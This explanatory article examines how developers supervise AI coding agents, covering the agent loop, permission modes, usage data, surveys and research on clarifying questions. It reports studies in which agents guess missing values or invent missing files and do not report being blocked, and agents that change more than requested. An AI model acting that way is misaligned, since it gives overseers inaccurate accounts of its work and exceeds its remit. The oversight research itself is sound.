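# Reviewing and overseeing AI coding agents that explore a codebase with little instruction

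## How a coding agent works from a vague request

A coding agent is a language model that works in a codebase by calling tools, reading the results and choosing what to call next. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are widely used examples. A developer types a request in ordinary language, which can be a single sentence, and the agent searches the code, opens files, runs commands and makes edits. Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) watched 19 experienced developers work with such agents. Their paper, *The Work Behind Delegation*, describes the developer's role as closer to supervising than to writing code. Supervising is hard partly because the agent makes dozens of small choices between the request and the result, and the developer sees few of them without looking for them.

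Take an invented case. Every night a company runs a job that writes each customer's orders to a file and delivers it. A developer on the team types: "The nightly export is slow. See what you can do." The codebase has 1,800 files. The agent runs 14 searches, opens 31 files and comes back with three options:

- add a database index, a lookup structure that spares the database from scanning a whole table
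- batch the queries, so that each one fetches many orders instead of one
- move the export to a queue, from which background workers take the work piece by piece

All three sound reasonable, but the agent has missed a second export path, which serves one customer. The code uses the word "feed" for this path, and none of the 14 searches included that word. The agent can also read a file that contains a production credential, the password to the company's live database.

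### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex works. The program around the model, called the harness, first assembles a prompt. The prompt contains the definitions of the available tools, a description of where the agent may write and when it must ask permission, any standing instructions, the current folder and, last, the developer's request. The harness sends this to the model, which returns either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as a search for the word "export". If the model requests a tool call, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. This repeats until the model returns a final message, and one request from the developer can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

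In the export case, the first search returned a list of file paths. The model requested one of those files, which contained a function that loaded orders one at a time. It then requested the file that defined the orders table, which had no index on the date column, and continued this way through 31 files. Nobody wrote this route down beforehand. Each step depended on what the previous one returned, so an early search for "feed" might have led to a different set of options.

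The model does not change files itself. The harness runs the tools the model calls, and the operating system or an outside service then does the work, according to the lecture slides of UT Austin's *Coding agent fundamentals*. This matters for oversight because the harness can block a call, record it or ask the developer about it before it runs. The harness also affects the quality of the work. The slides cite a test by the software company LangChain in which one model's score on 89 terminal tasks rose from 52.8 to 66.5 after changes to the harness alone. The change that helped most was a rule requiring the agent to run a check on its work. Without that rule, the agent had re-read its code, found it fine and stopped.

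The tools are fairly ordinary. Anthropic's *Tools reference* for Claude Code lists tools that find files by name, search the text inside files, read files, and edit them by replacing an exact string. It also lists a shell tool, which runs commands and has by far the widest reach. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the agent can use the shell to do anything the developer could do from the command line. The agent can also search the web and, if the developer connects them, call outside services.

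### Terms from ordinary software work

A repository is the folder that holds a project's code and the history of its changes. A branch is a separate line of changes that keeps unfinished work out of the main version. A commit is one saved set of changes, with a short message explaining it. A diff is the line-by-line record of what changed in the code. A pull request is a proposal to merge one branch into another, and colleagues usually read its diff and comment before anyone accepts it. A test is code that runs other code and compares the result with the expected one.

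A permission prompt is a request for the developer to approve one action before it runs. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's prompt for a shell command shows the command with a short description, and the developer can approve it once, approve similar commands from then on, or refuse. Some prompts also offer a switch to auto mode, in which a second model, called a classifier, decides whether an action may run. In planning mode, the agent explores and proposes an approach but does not edit the code until the developer approves.

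A coding agent can read files without triggering a permission prompt. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, this is true even in Manual mode, which Anthropic recommends to developers who want to review every action. Manual mode prompts before edits and most shell commands, so the 14 searches and 31 file reads in the export case would produce no prompts if the files were inside the project folder. Recent versions of Claude Code start interactive sessions in auto mode, where the default rules let the agent read .env files, which hold credentials in many projects. A developer who doesn't want the agent to read such a file has to set that limit in advance.

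### Why the agent sees only part of the code

The agent read only 31 of the 1,800 files, less than 2 percent, partly because of its context window. This is the maximum amount of text that a model can handle in one call. The files share that space with the conversation, command outputs and standing instructions, and a large codebase often doesn't fit. Filling the window can also cause problems. *The Missing Complement* (2026) cites studies from 2024 and 2025 in which language models often overlooked relevant content as the context grew, though newer models may do better.

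When the context window is nearly full, the harness replaces the conversation with a summary, a step known as compaction. Anthropic warns that compaction can lose detailed instructions from early in the conversation. Code could be lost too, so by its fortieth step the agent may have only half a sentence about a file it read in its third.

The agent's search tools further limit what it sees. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's file-name search returns at most 100 results. Its text search skips files that Git, the version-control program, has been told to ignore, and it returns only the paths of matching files unless the agent asks for the matching lines. A text search also finds only the pattern it is given, so a search for "export" will miss a file that uses the word "feed" instead.

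*ContextBench* (2026) measured how much relevant code agents miss. Expert developers marked the code needed to resolve each of 1,136 real issues from 66 repositories, and the benchmark compared this with the code that agents retrieved. On a subset of 500 tasks, four models in the same simple harness covered between 59 percent (Gemini 2.5 Pro) and 72 percent (Claude Sonnet 4.5) of the marked files. More elaborate harnesses made little difference. These figures probably exaggerate the gap for today's agents, since the models date from 2025 and the benchmark over-represents hard tasks. They also seem to count only the code that the agent named as essential just before it submitted its change, so the agent may well have opened more. However, *ContextBench* also found that agents often opened the right code but didn't use it, so the fact that an agent read a file is weak evidence that the file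 shaped its answer.

*The Working Set of a Coding Agent* (Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues, 2026) tested what agents do when they lack a fact they need. The researchers built the tasks themselves, so they knew which facts each edit required and could withhold some of them. The agents tended to carry on, guessing the missing value or making up the missing file, and so produced wrong work rather than incomplete work. Depending on the model, agents reported being blocked in anywhere from none of the trials to all of them.

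This evidence is strong for unfamiliar code but weaker for well-known code. When agents in the same study worked on issues from well-known open-source projects, what they read did not predict whether they succeeded. Mohammadi and colleagues think this is probably because the models already knew those projects from training. A company's private export code seems closer to the invented tasks.

Letting the agent read more may not solve the problem. *RepoMirage* (2026) modified repository tasks to require a broader view of the code. The agents opened more files before editing, but they struggled to use the extra material to make effective changes. Finding the missed feed also requires a search that starts from a proposed change and looks for the other files it would affect. *Agent Retrieval Bench* (Qin and Xie, 2026) tests this separately from other searches, such as finding the code behind an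 error. An agent can be good at locating the slow function but fail to find what else depends on it.

### What the request leaves open

An underspecified request leaves out goals, limits or success criteria that would change what the right result is. For example, "The nightly export is slow" doesn't say what needs to improve. The files may reach customers too late in the morning, or the job may finish on time but slow down everything else that uses the database overnight. The best fix depends on which problem the user means. An index speeds up lookups but adds some work to every write. A queue can spread the load across the night, but it may not deliver the last file any sooner, and someone has to run and maintain it.

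The developer hasn't said whether the files must stay exactly as they are, or whether the agent may alter the database or add a new service. It's also unclear which exports count, though the customer with the separate feed would presumably include theirs. "See what you can do" could mean "look into it and report back" or "fix it", depending on the developer, and an agent that takes the second reading will start editing.

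Many other gaps are harmless because the agent can fill them from the repository. The developer did not name the file that contains the export or explain how to run the tests, but the agent can find both. UT Austin advises developers to name the result they want and add the constraints that the agent cannot find in the repository. Problems arise when the agent guesses at something that only a person could tell it. One developer in the study by Park and colleagues said that a plan never captures all of their intent, and that guesses fill some of the gaps and become visible only at review.

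### Four things a developer can review

The agent's account is its report of what it found in the codebase. In the export case, the agent reports that one function runs a separate query for every order, and that this function produces the nightly export. The model writes the account afterward, so it is not a direct record of what the agent read. Even if every sentence about the 31 files were accurate, the account would still mislead, because a reader would take "the nightly export" to mean the whole export.

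The plan is the approach the agent proposes before it edits, with or without alternatives, such as the three options here. A plan can follow sensibly from the account and still be wrong because the account is wrong. For example, batching the queries in the main export leaves the feed as slow as before, and might break the feed if the two share code.

An action is a single tool call, such as reading the file with the credential, running the tests or contacting a service. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code saves each message, tool call and result to a file on the developer's machine, so the developer can review the actions later. Claude Code can restore files to an earlier state, but it cannot reverse what a command did to a database or a remote service.

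The diff is the most exact of the four, and many developers are used to reviewing little else. It shows every changed line and nothing else. It won't include the feed if the agent never touched it, or a query the agent ran against the live database with the production credential.

Approving one of these does not mean approving another. UT Austin's slides apply this to plans and diffs. The developer decides whether this is the right change to make before the edits, and whether the edits actually made that change before accepting the result. The slides warn that people skip the second decision because they liked the plan, and suggest choosing the evidence for it "before you have a diff to like". For the export, that evidence could be a timed run plus a comparison of every customer's file before and after. The comparison would also help because whoever sets it up has to list every customer,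 including the one with the feed.

A developer can also skip all of this and accept the agent's code without reading it, going by whether the program seems to run. The computer scientist Andrej Karpathy coined the term "vibe coding" for this style of work in early 2025. Both ways of working may begin with the same vague request, but in vibe coding nobody checks the work before relying on it. That can be a sensible choice for a weekend project, because the person who skips the reading also bears the consequences. With the export, the main job would get faster and the tests might well pass, but if the change broke the feed, the company could hear about it first from the customer.

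## How the developer's work shifts from writing to supervising

Engineers studied how people supervise machines long before coding agents existed. Thomas Sheridan, whose work covered aircraft autopilots and industrial robots, called this human supervisory control and divided the supervisor's job into five stages: plan, teach, monitor, intervene and learn. For example, the supervisor of a welding robot plans by working out what the robot can do, which seams it should weld and within what limits, then teaches by turning that plan into instructions the robot can execute. The supervisor monitors the arm as it moves and intervenes if it drifts, either by returning to teaching and revising the instructions or by taking the controls. After a satisfactory job, the supervisor learns by reviewing what happened and applying it to the next plan.

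Sheridan's five-stage model was based on machines that mostly did what a person had specified, but a coding agent decides much of how to do a task itself. Park and colleagues therefore asked how well the five stages describe what a developer does with an agent, and ended up with seven stages.

### From five stages to seven

The 19 developers in the study each brought a task from one of their own projects and spent about 40 minutes on it with their usual agent, thinking aloud. They then drew a diagram of how they supervise it. The researchers drafted a set of supervision stages from eight sessions and checked it against the other 11, dropping one stage and adding one loop. The final stages are plan, monitor, wait, review, teach, manual fix and update assets.

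Developers no longer taught the agent in a separate step before the run. They write the plan in ordinary language and the agent acts on it directly, so, as one participant put it, "the planning itself was the teaching". This saves work, but it probably also removes a check. Programming a robot forces the supervisor to settle the details the robot needs, whereas an agent will start from "See what you can do" and fill in the rest.

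What Sheridan called monitoring became three activities: monitoring, waiting and reviewing. Some agents can run for long stretches without input, so developers often leave them to work. One participant used the time to plan and start other work, and another sometimes watched YouTube. Sheridan treated checking the finished work as part of monitoring, but the participants reviewed it separately, often more than once, for example by running the tests and then trying out the feature by hand.

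Participants intervened in two ways, "teach" and "manual fix". In a "teach" intervention, the developer sends a follow-up prompt and the agent runs again, so the developer goes back to monitoring or waiting. In a "manual fix", the developer edits the code and returns straight to review. Participants fixed code by hand when the change was simple or when they expected more prompting to take longer.

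The last change is that the developers in the study sometimes wrote lessons into a context file or project document, where the lessons could guide the agent next time. In Sheridan's model, the lessons improve the supervisor's understanding instead. In the export case, a developer who knows about the feed could tell the agent about it (teach) and then add a line to the context file to note that "feed" also means an export (update assets).

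The seven stages describe how people work, but the study did not test whether working this way produces better software. The researchers also showed participants Sheridan's five stages before asking for the diagrams, and this may still have shaped what people drew even though they were told not to feel bound by the model. Every task had a clear goal that fitted into 40 minutes, so the tasks were better defined than a vague request about unfamiliar code.

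Park and colleagues then applied the stages to discussions among developers on Reddit. In the first 30 threads they coded, they found 366 passages about review, five times as many as the 73 about monitoring the agent as it worked. Another 204 were about planning and 40 about manual fixes. These counts don't measure how much time developers spend on each stage, since the researchers picked threads that were rich in such passages and people tend to post about what gives them trouble.

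### Four forms of oversight

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, reached a similar picture from interviews. They spoke to 17 regular users of coding agents in July and August 2025 and distinguished four forms of oversight:

- **A priori control** covers what the developer sets up before handing over a task, such as standing instructions or a list of things the agent may not delete. Several participants felt that they had little real control over the agent even so.
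- **Co-planning** is working out the approach together with the agent and breaking the task into small pieces. The difficulty is knowing how much detail the agent needs.
- **Real-time monitoring** is watching the agent and stepping in during the run. One participant found that redirecting a run rarely got it back on track, so he stopped it, rewrote the prompt and started again.
- **Post hoc review** is checking and correcting the result. Each correction can touch other parts of the code, so developers felt they had to review everything again.

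The two schemes overlap heavily, as the table shows.

| | Sheridan | Seven stages | Four forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the run | Plan, teach | Plan | A priori control, co-planning |
| During the run | Monitor, intervene | Monitor, wait | Real-time monitoring |
| After the run | No separate stage for review | Review, teach, manual fix | Post hoc review |
| Between tasks | Learn | Update assets | Upkeep of standing instructions, under a priori control |

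The interview scheme has no category for waiting, although participants waited often. They rarely monitored the agent in real time, and most never deliberately read its reasoning. Dhanorkar and colleagues think this is because participants handed over small tasks, which on production software usually took the agent between a few dozen seconds and a minute. There's little to gain from watching such a short run.

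Twelve of the 17 interviewees worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The paper acknowledges that its neat division by time comes partly from the questions, because the interviewer asked separately about the time before, during and after a run.

### What Anthropic's usage data show

These two studies observed or interviewed 36 people in total, while Anthropic can draw on records of millions of interactions with its products. Its *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses records from late 2025 and early 2026 to measure how long Claude Code works on its own and how often users step in. It counts a turn from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

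The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, but the longest turns grew much longer. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, while nearly every percentile below the 99th stayed about the same. The rise was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic doubts that better models alone explain it. The 99.9th percentile has dropped somewhat since mid-January, and Anthropic suggests this is because the number of users doubled and people came back from the holidays to more tightly defined work.

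Users with more experience give the agent more freedom. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in roughly 20 percent of sessions, and this rises to over 40 percent by 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupt more often, in around 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for users with around 10 sessions.

A later analysis, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), examined who made the decisions in about 400,000 sessions. A model read each session, listed the meaningful decisions and attributed each one to the user or the agent. On average, users made about 70 percent of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take, but only 20 percent of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. This supports the idea that developers now mostly direct the work. However, the analysis excluded non-interactive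 use, a substantial share of activity in which nobody steers the agent during the run.

### Does more interrupting mean closer watching?

Anthropic interprets the rise in both automatic approval and interruptions as a change in how people supervise. New users approve each action before it happens, so they rarely need to stop a run. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong, which Anthropic says suggests "some form of active monitoring".

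This is plausible, because interruptions nearly doubled when they should have fallen if experienced users had simply stopped paying attention. But several other things could produce the same numbers, including two that Anthropic names. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more input from a person. Claude Code also asked for manual approval by default at the time, so new users started out approving actions whether or not they preferred to.

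Turn length also matters because Anthropic counts interruptions per turn, and a longer turn gives the user more time to interrupt. If experienced users' turns lasted twice as long, going from 5 to 9 percent would mean no more interruptions per minute. There is some indirect evidence that their turns are longer. In the later analysis, Anthropic found that a prompt from a user with expert knowledge of the task set off about 12 actions, compared with about five for a novice. Knowing the task is different from having used Claude Code a lot, but users who know the task may well also have more experience with Claude Code.

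Developers also interrupt agents for reasons other than correcting them. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, Anthropic found that 32 percent supplied missing technical context or corrected the agent. Another 17 percent came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 7 percent, the user already had enough help to continue alone, and in another 7 percent, the user wanted to take the next step themselves, such as testing by hand. A developer who comes back from lunch, finds the agent still running and stops it would count as interrupting, even though they hadn't been monitoring it.

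The two figures are averages across all users at a given level of experience, so they don't show whether someone who turns on automatic approval then watches that session. The data cover accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by mid-February 2026 must have averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have worked differently from the start.

Among Anthropic's own staff, human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This could mean that people needed to step in less. On Anthropic's public interface for developers, which covers many agents besides Claude Code, 87 percent of tool calls on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67 percent on complex ones. Both percentages are probably too high, because the model that classified the calls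 sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. Anthropic says the gap arises because approving each step becomes impractical as the steps add up. That is reasonable, but the harder work still gets less human involvement.

The data make it less likely that experienced users stop paying attention altogether, but they don't show what users were doing during the roughly 91 percent of turns that nobody interrupted, or whether the interruptions came in time to prevent a mistake. Outsiders can't check the underlying sessions. Anthropic's researchers couldn't inspect them manually either, for privacy reasons, so they relied on Claude to classify the reasons for interrupting. Anthropic also sells the product and uses the findings to argue against rules that would require a person to approve every action. I wouldn't dismiss the numbers for that reason, but I would want independent data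 before basing a policy on this interpretation of them. The figures for automatic approval are also out of date, because auto mode is now the default for interactive sessions.

### How much autonomy developers grant

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of developers run in August and September 2026. The researchers recruited through social media, referrals and Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in research. They kept 203 of 583 submissions. They removed incomplete and duplicate responses, failed attention checks and a few entries from self-identified bots. The largest group they removed was 251 responses from the social media and referral group that took under 13 minutes on a survey designed for 20 to 30. Such strict filtering makes sense when AI systems can fill in surveys, though it may have removed some real developers.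 About 64 percent of respondents lived in the United States, half used agents daily and 79 percent listed Claude Code among the agents they used most. The survey reached only people who currently use agents, and the researchers don't claim it represents developers in general.

Respondents rated how much autonomy they gave agents in 11 activities, from 1 for close supervision to 5 for independent work. For testing, 53 percent chose a 4 or 5, compared with 34 percent for planning. But ratings varied widely within each activity. For example, 13 percent let agents plan independently, while 12 percent closely supervised testing.

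Wu and colleagues then estimated that differences between developers explained 27.6 percent of the variance in the ratings, while differences between activities explained 2.1 percent. One reason for the gap may be that many agents set permissions for a whole session or project, so a developer's habits carry over from one kind of work to the next. The researchers suggest that teams agree on permissions instead of leaving them to each person.

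Developers may still take the activity into account, because the remaining 70.3 percent of the variance includes each developer's own pattern as well as measurement error. If one developer trusts the agent with tests but not with security, and another does the reverse, the two activities look the same on average even though both developers distinguish between them. Some of the 27.6 percent may come from people using the scale differently, with one person's 3 being another's 4.

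### Why developers step in, and what it costs them

In the same survey, 57 percent said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. By contrast, people rarely watched in the interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues. The survey is a year newer, and agents may have taken on longer tasks since the interviews, but respondents may also have overstated how much they watch. Wu and colleagues suggest, as a hypothesis to test, that attention may have moved from approving actions to watching output, since many respondents often approved some actions without looking closely.

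Developers most often said they had intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction (65 percent), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54 percent), or changed more than requested (51 percent). Only 34 percent said they had stepped in because the agent was about to run a risky or destructive command. Such commands may still be just as much of a problem, since the lower figure could mean that they are rarer or that developers don't notice them in time. The responses suggest that much of the supervision consists of correcting the agent's understanding of the task, and a setting that controls how independently the agent works won't do that.

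Of the respondents, 83 percent said agents reduced their workload, and 72 percent said agents reduced the mental effort that tasks require. Yet 63 percent rated at least five of 10 supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. The activities most often rated this way were understanding and reviewing code the respondents hadn't written (59 percent), tracking changes across files, sessions or agents (58 percent), and dealing with uncertainty about whether the output was correct and complete (57 percent).

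Half the respondents reported both the lighter workload and the demanding supervision. Both can be true, because a developer may have less work overall while the remaining work is harder. Wu and colleagues connect this to psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument that automation can leave people with the hardest part of the job, monitoring a system they no longer operate. The claim about mental effort is harder to reconcile with the ratings. Some people may agree with most survey statements regardless of content, which the researchers list as a possible source of error. The survey also didn't measure hours, so it can't show whether developers save more time on writing code than they spend checking it.

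### Managing the loop instead of inspecting the output

If supervision is this demanding, developers could supervise the process the agent follows instead of each output, as Morris (2026) argues in *Humans and Agents in Software Engineering Loops*. Morris, of the consultancy Thoughtworks, separates the "why loop", in which people turn ideas into working software and revise the ideas, from the "how loop", which produces the code, tests and other material. In vibe coding, people stay outside the how loop. Developers who inspect every line are in the loop, and he argues that they become a bottleneck because agents write code faster than people can read it. He wants them to be "on the loop", building and maintaining the agent's process. He calls this process the harness, using the word more broadly than for the program around the model. It includes specifications, quality checks and guidance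 on how to work.

The difference shows when the agent makes a mistake. Suppose a developer notices that a change to the nightly export has broken the feed. Someone in the loop would fix the code or tell the agent to. Someone on the loop would also ask why nothing caught the problem, and might turn the before-and-after comparison of customer files into a permanent check on the export code. Morris would eventually have agents propose such improvements, and let some take effect without human approval once people had gained confidence in the proposals.

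Some developers already work this way. One Reddit user quoted by Park and colleagues got tired of writing the same review comments and built an automatic check that runs before each commit. The approach also fits the answers Wu and colleagues got when they asked what would make developers give agents more autonomy. Of 175 usable answers, 66 percent mentioned more reliable work, and 59 percent mentioned limits on the agent, a view of what it is doing or a way to undo its mistakes.

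Morris argues from experience, without measurements, and assumes that similar problems come up often enough to justify the work of improving the harness. The argument also assumes that the team can turn what it wants into checks, which is easier for "every customer's file stays the same" than for "this design will be easy to maintain". Finally, it assumes that people still understand the system well enough to notice the failures that the checks miss.

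These assumptions hold best for routine work on a system the team knows well. Morris expects agents to need the least human involvement in common, standard types of work. The vague request about the export fits that description less well. Comparing customer files would protect the feed only if whoever wrote the comparison knew that the feed existed.

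## Deciding what to specify and when the agent should ask

A developer can fill a gap in a request before the agent starts, let the agent ask about it, or let the agent make an assumption and report it. Most requests involve more than one of these. For the nightly export, the developer might specify that the contents of customers' files must not change, let the agent ask which deadline matters, and let it choose the batch size as long as it reports what it chose.

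Specifying takes the developer's time, and some of that time goes to details the agent would have found in the code anyway. It also covers only the gaps the developer knows about, and someone who joined the team last month may never have heard of the feed. Questions interrupt the developer, and the agent may sit idle until an answer comes. Reporting an assumption takes the least effort at the start, but it helps only if the developer reads the report before much work depends on the assumption.

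An agent can also fail to notice the gap. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of agents that research a topic and write up the answer, sorts their responses to vague queries into asking a question, stating an assumption and proceeding, and showing no sign of recognizing the ambiguity. The same categories fit coding agents. In the export case, the agent never noticed the feed, so it had no assumption to report.

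### When a loose request is right

A loose request suits diagnosis, because the developer doesn't yet know what to ask for. If a nightly export is slow and the developer writes "Add an index on the date column", the agent will probably add one, even if the export spends most of its time delivering files. "Find out where the export spends its time, and don't change anything" leaves the agent free to search and sets the only limit that matters.

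Loose requests also suit learning a codebase, because a developer who doesn't know the code can't name the relevant files or constraints in advance. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 54 percent of respondents used agents to explore unfamiliar codebases or technologies. Loose requests work for disposable trials too. The developer could have the agent build a rough version of each of the three options on a separate branch, time them on test data and then delete all three. Wang, Yang and colleagues, in *Position: Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research*, describe users who sometimes give only a high-level goal, for broad exploration or a quick prototype, and at other times want a precise, local change.

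A loose request is a poor choice when other people will rely on the result, when the agent's actions are hard to undo, or when the developer would struggle to tell a good result from a bad one. A change to the live export meets all three conditions. Wang and colleagues describe a "clarification spiral" in which the agent starts building on wrong assumptions, the user rejects the result and adds requests, and new misunderstandings appear. They don't measure how common this is, but one of Wu and colleagues' respondents complained of "spending more time explaining the codebase and correcting assumptions".

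The developer can often make a loose request for the diagnosis and a tighter one for the change. Conversations between people suggest that many of the gaps in a request come out early. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyzed real exchanges between clients and freelancers on Upwork. Of the requirements that clients left out of their first request and mentioned later, an average of 69 percent came up in the first quarter of the conversation. The rest came up later, so even good questions at the start won't catch everything.

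### When a question is worth its cost

A question is worth asking when the chance of a wrong assumption, multiplied by the rework it would cause, exceeds the cost of asking:

*chance of being wrong × rework > cost of asking*

Suppose the agent assumes that "slow" means the files reach customers too late. There is a 30 percent chance that the developer meant something else, a wrong guess would cause 60 minutes of rework, and answering a question would take the developer 5 minutes. The expected rework is 0.3 × 60 = 18 minutes, which is more than 5, so the agent should ask. Now suppose the agent must name a new setting. There is a 10 percent chance that the developer will want a different name, and changing it would take 10 minutes. The expected rework is 0.1 × 10 = 1 minute, which is less than 5, so the agent should proceed without asking.

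Asking can be worthwhile even when an assumption is probably right, if a mistake would be discovered late. Suppose the agent assumes that the order of rows in a customer's file doesn't matter, and this has a 10 percent chance of being wrong. If the mistake would take 10 minutes to fix during review, the expected time lost is one minute, so asking isn't worth it. But the tests may not check row order. If the customer's import program breaks a week later, the team might spend eight hours finding the cause and sending corrected files. With the same 10 percent chance, the expected time lost is 48 minutes, so the agent should ask.

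Rework cannot restore what an irreversible action destroys. For example, an agent might plan to delete old export records that have no backup because it assumes nobody needs them. Even if the team values the records at only 100 hours of work, a 5-minute question is worth asking whenever the chance of a mistake is above 1 in 1,200. Nobody can estimate a chance that finely, so it is simpler to require a question before every irreversible action. Developers seem to want a similar rule. In the survey, 65 percent wanted the agent to check in before it changed critical, production or security-sensitive code.

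Reporting an assumption can take less of the developer's time than asking, if the agent reports it early. If the agent writes "I assume the files arrive too late" at the top of its plan, the developer might need half a minute to read it and, if it's wrong, 5 minutes to correct it. With a 30% chance that it's wrong, the average is 0.5 + 0.3 × 5 = 2 minutes, less than the question would take. If the agent first reports the assumption in its summary after the edits and it's wrong, the developer faces the full hour of rework.

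Questions also vary in how much they delay the agent and interrupt the person answering. A question sent on Friday evening can stall the run until Monday, unless the agent can continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer. Four questions in one message are usually less disruptive than four sent separately.

For the export, the agent should ask what "slow" means, whether the files must stay exactly as they are, and whether it may alter the database. It can choose the batch size and the names itself. The calculation doesn't help with the feed, because the agent can't estimate the chance of being wrong about something it hasn't noticed.

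### Do agents notice what is missing?

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested three abilities separately: noticing that a request is incomplete, asking for the missing details, and using the answers to solve the task. It used 500 real issues from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark whose human annotators had checked that each issue contained enough information to solve it. GPT-4o wrote a shorter version of each that kept the technical terms but dropped much of the detail, especially code snippets and error messages. Agents worked from the full issue, from the short version with nobody to ask, or from the short version with GPT-4o playing a user who had the full issue.

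To test whether agents notice missing information, the researchers gave them full and short issues at random and told them they could ask questions. An ideal agent would ask only about the short issues, and guessing would score 50 percent. With a neutral prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 told the two apart 74 percent of the time, and the other five models scored between 48 and 69 percent. A prompt that called questions critical to success raised Claude Sonnet 4 to 89 percent, but Qwen 3 Coder still never asked anything, and Llama 3.1 70B asked about nearly every issue. Telling an agent to ask more can therefore produce more questions without making it better at knowing when to ask.

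When the prompt required asking, every model solved significantly more of the short issues than it did without answers, with a relative gain of up to 74 percent. At that gain, a model that had solved 20 percent of the issues would solve about 35 percent. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89 percent of its score on the full issues. Real developers may be less helpful than the simulated user, which always cooperated and knew which files needed changing. The short issues also lacked more concrete detail than naturally vague issues tend to. All the models date from 2024 and 2025, so their scores are weak evidence about current agents.

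In *SWE-Clar*, published in October 2026, Li and colleagues tested current models on 100 tasks built from Upwork jobs that had each paid at least $4,000. The agent receives some files and an incomplete request for new software. It can question a simulated client for as long as it chooses, then builds the software without further contact. It passes only if the software passes every acceptance test. The researchers also ran two of the models without any questions and with the complete requirements.

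| Model | No questions | After asking | Complete requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Asking closed between half and two-thirds of the gap. The best of the nine models tested, GPT-6 Astra, passed 67 percent of the tasks after asking. The effect is probably smaller in an existing codebase. The tests require the software to start in a certain way and accept certain inputs, which an agent building something new often can't guess. The export code already contains most of these details. The instructions required the agents to clarify important details, so the results don't show whether they would have asked unprompted.

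*CONTRA* (2026) reports that when a method leaves the model to decide whether to ask, the model often misses necessary questions. The paper's own method found more of these questions than Claude Code or OpenHands, an open platform for coding agents. The researchers tested recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but they used programming problems rather than whole repositories and had their own method to promote. There is still little independent evidence on how well current agents notice gaps in real codebases.

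An agent may still misunderstand an answer it gets. Li and colleagues quizzed each agent on the requirements in a separate run, so that the quiz couldn't influence the software. Depending on the model, agents gave wrong answers about 3 to 6 percent of the requirements that the client had fully explained. When an agent described a requirement correctly, its code met that requirement 86 to 91 percent of the time, compared with 34 to 68 percent when the description was wrong. A developer can check for misunderstandings with little effort by having the agent restate the requirements before it edits anything. A wrong restatement is a good reason to stop, although the code can still fail to meet a requirement that the agent restated correctly.

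### Which questions help

Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026), in *Asking What Matters*, measured which missing information hurts coding agents' performance most. They sorted the information missing from vague issues into six categories, including error information, expected behavior and implementation details. They then used GPT-5 to rewrite SWE-bench Verified issues without some of these categories of information, and had a single agent attempt 700 of the rewrites. The agent solved 23.7 percent, compared with 43.8 percent when the issues were complete.

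The researchers compared the categories using Shapley values, which average how much each category adds to predicted success across combinations of the others. Error information scored highest at 0.18, followed by implementation details at 0.10 and expected behavior at 0.06. The confidence intervals overlap, so the researchers treat the order as a trend rather than an established ranking. They also found that the information people most often leave out isn't what matters most, but the paper is inconsistent about which category is missing most often, so that finding needs checking.

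The ranking makes sense for bug reports, where an error message can point almost directly to the faulty code. The nearest equivalent for the export would be a log showing how long each step took on a slow night. The low score for expected behavior may not apply to the export, because "slow" has several plausible meanings, whereas the right behavior is often easy to guess from a bug report.

The user also has to be able to answer the question. The researchers counted a question as answerable if the full issue contained the information and the rewrite didn't. By this measure, only 37 percent of GPT-5's questions were answerable. These tended to be about something specific that a user could see or share, such as a software version or the output of a command. Unanswerable questions were often about the system's internal workings. The full issue only approximates what a real person knows, and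 a developer on the export team could look up more than it contains. Still, if a question has only a 37 percent chance of getting a useful answer, the expected saving falls from 18 minutes to about 7, barely more than the 5 minutes the question takes.

More questions didn't reliably lead to more solved issues. Vijayvargiya and colleagues trained a small model to ask relevant, answerable questions and compared it with GPT-5 on 250 issues. The agent solved 22.4 percent of the issues without any questions, 35.6 percent with GPT-5's questions, and 36.8 percent with the small model's. The last two results differ by three issues, although GPT-5 asked an average of 5.1 questions per issue and the small model asked 3.0.

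An agent can also ask fewer questions if it searches first. In *Ambig-SWE*, the Claude Sonnet models explored the code and then asked mostly about what they couldn't find there. Claude Sonnet 4 asked roughly four questions per issue and Qwen 3 Coder roughly six, but they gained similar amounts of information. For the export, an agent that searches first could limit its questions to things like when customers need their files. "Which customers complained?" might be the best question, since the developer can probably find out and the answer could lead to the feed.

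### Why Claude Code stops to ask

Usage data that Anthropic published in February 2026 include the reasons Claude Code stopped on its own. In a sample of 500,000 completed turns, it most often stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches (35 percent). It also stopped to gather diagnostic information or test results (21 percent), clarify a vague or incomplete request (13 percent), ask for missing credentials or access (12 percent), and get approval before acting (11 percent).

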